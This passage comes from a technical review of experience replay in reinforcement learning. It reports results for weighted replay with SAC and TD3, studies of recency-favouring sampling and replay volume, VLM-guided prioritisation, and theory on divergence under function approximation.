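4. Multiply each squared error in the value fit by the result.

The power greatly weakens the correction. A pair that is 100 times as common in recent data counts only 2.5 times as much as one that is equally common in both buffers. Van der Laan and Kallus moderated their estimated ratios in the same way.

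The table shows the average of the best returns reached in five runs. TD3 is another actor-critic method.

| Task | SAC | SAC with weights | TD3 | TD3 with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,004 | 2,395 | 2,486 | 3,003 |
| Walker | 3,862 | 3,855 | 4,212 | 5,159 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,548 | 7,037 | 4,295 | 6,184 |
| Ant | 3,138 | 3,857 | 2,969 | 3,864 |
| Humanoid | 5,515 | 6,436 | not tested | not tested |

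Prioritised replay lowered SAC's result on four of the five tasks. On Humanoid, the correlation between fitted action values and observed returns rose from 0.41 to 0.74 with the new weights. This suggests the new weights improved the value estimates, although each correlation comes from only 20 runs and the two sets of runs used different policies. The benefit on Hopper faded late in training. Sinha and colleagues explain that by then even the large buffer held almost only data from nearly optimal policies, so there was little lag left to correct.

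### When the sampling rule matters now

Uniform sampling is still a common default in recent continuous-control methods. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, find that whether non-uniform sampling helps depends largely on replay volume, the number of stored transitions a method trains on per new step. Replay volume is 8 in the DQN setup above.

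One study compared uniform sampling with a smooth preference for recent data on 13 simulated humanoid tasks. It varied the replay volume, the number of transitions sampled for training per environment step, by changing the number of updates from two per step to one every 16 steps and the batch size from 256 to 16. At high replay volume, the two sampling rules performed about equally because even uniform sampling used plenty of recent transitions. The advantage of favoring recent data grew as the replay volume fell. Low replay volumes are typical when many simulators run in parallel and produce data faster than the network can train on them.

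A second test used three rules for favouring recent data to see whether the choice of rule matters. All three had the same average recency of 0.85, on a scale from 0 for the oldest transition to 1 for the newest. The table compares their learning curves with that of uniform sampling from a million transitions.

| Rule | Change in area under the learning curve |
|---|---|
| Smooth preference over the whole buffer | +12.9% |
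| Uniform sampling from the latest 300,000 | +4.6% |
| Emphasizing Recent Experience, an older rule | −41.4% |

Under the smooth rule, the newest transition is about 740 times as likely to appear as the oldest, but no transition drops out. Korniak and colleagues attribute the ranking to entropy, which was highest for the smooth rule and lowest for the older rule. This agrees with the earlier findings that favour broad weights. However, the entropies differ only modestly, and a comparison of three rules leaves other causes possible, especially for a loss as large as 41%.

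*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) sets priorities with a vision-language model rather than by error or recency. On two tasks with five runs each, this raised the success rate after a million steps to 100% and 88%, compared with 76% and 62% for prioritising by error and 20% and 44% for uniform sampling. Multiplying the model's priority by the error raised the success rate on the second task to 94%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritised replay to training language models.

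### Which failures appear in large networks

Theory does not rule out many failures at ordinary discount factors. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) proves that linear Q-learning converges if the data policy's actions cover the features of every possible greedy policy well enough. This requirement gets stricter as the discount factor γ rises. If all actions have features of the same length, it can hold only for γ below about 0.71.

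Yet in practice, the values seem to rarely grow without limit as they do in the two-state evaluation example. Fu and colleagues saw this divergence in 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation, and they cite a 2018 study that rarely found it in variants of DQN on Atari games.

Training can converge to wrong values even when the network is large enough. Kumar and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on small problems whose optimal values it could represent, and gave it every transition. Training on the current policy's visits still settled on poor values. Training from a replay buffer did so less often, but its errors sometimes rose sharply after the policy had become nearly optimal. The researchers could diagnose these failures only because they knew the optimal values, which are unknown for large tasks.

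The clear demonstrations that state weighting can cause persistent switching between bad policies all come from constructed problems, such as Russo's chains, the four-state example and the deliberately small networks of Young and Sutton. Tests on large networks show that changing the replay distribution can change returns considerably. But these tests mostly measure returns, and favoring recent data changes the approximation error, the targets and the coverage all at once.
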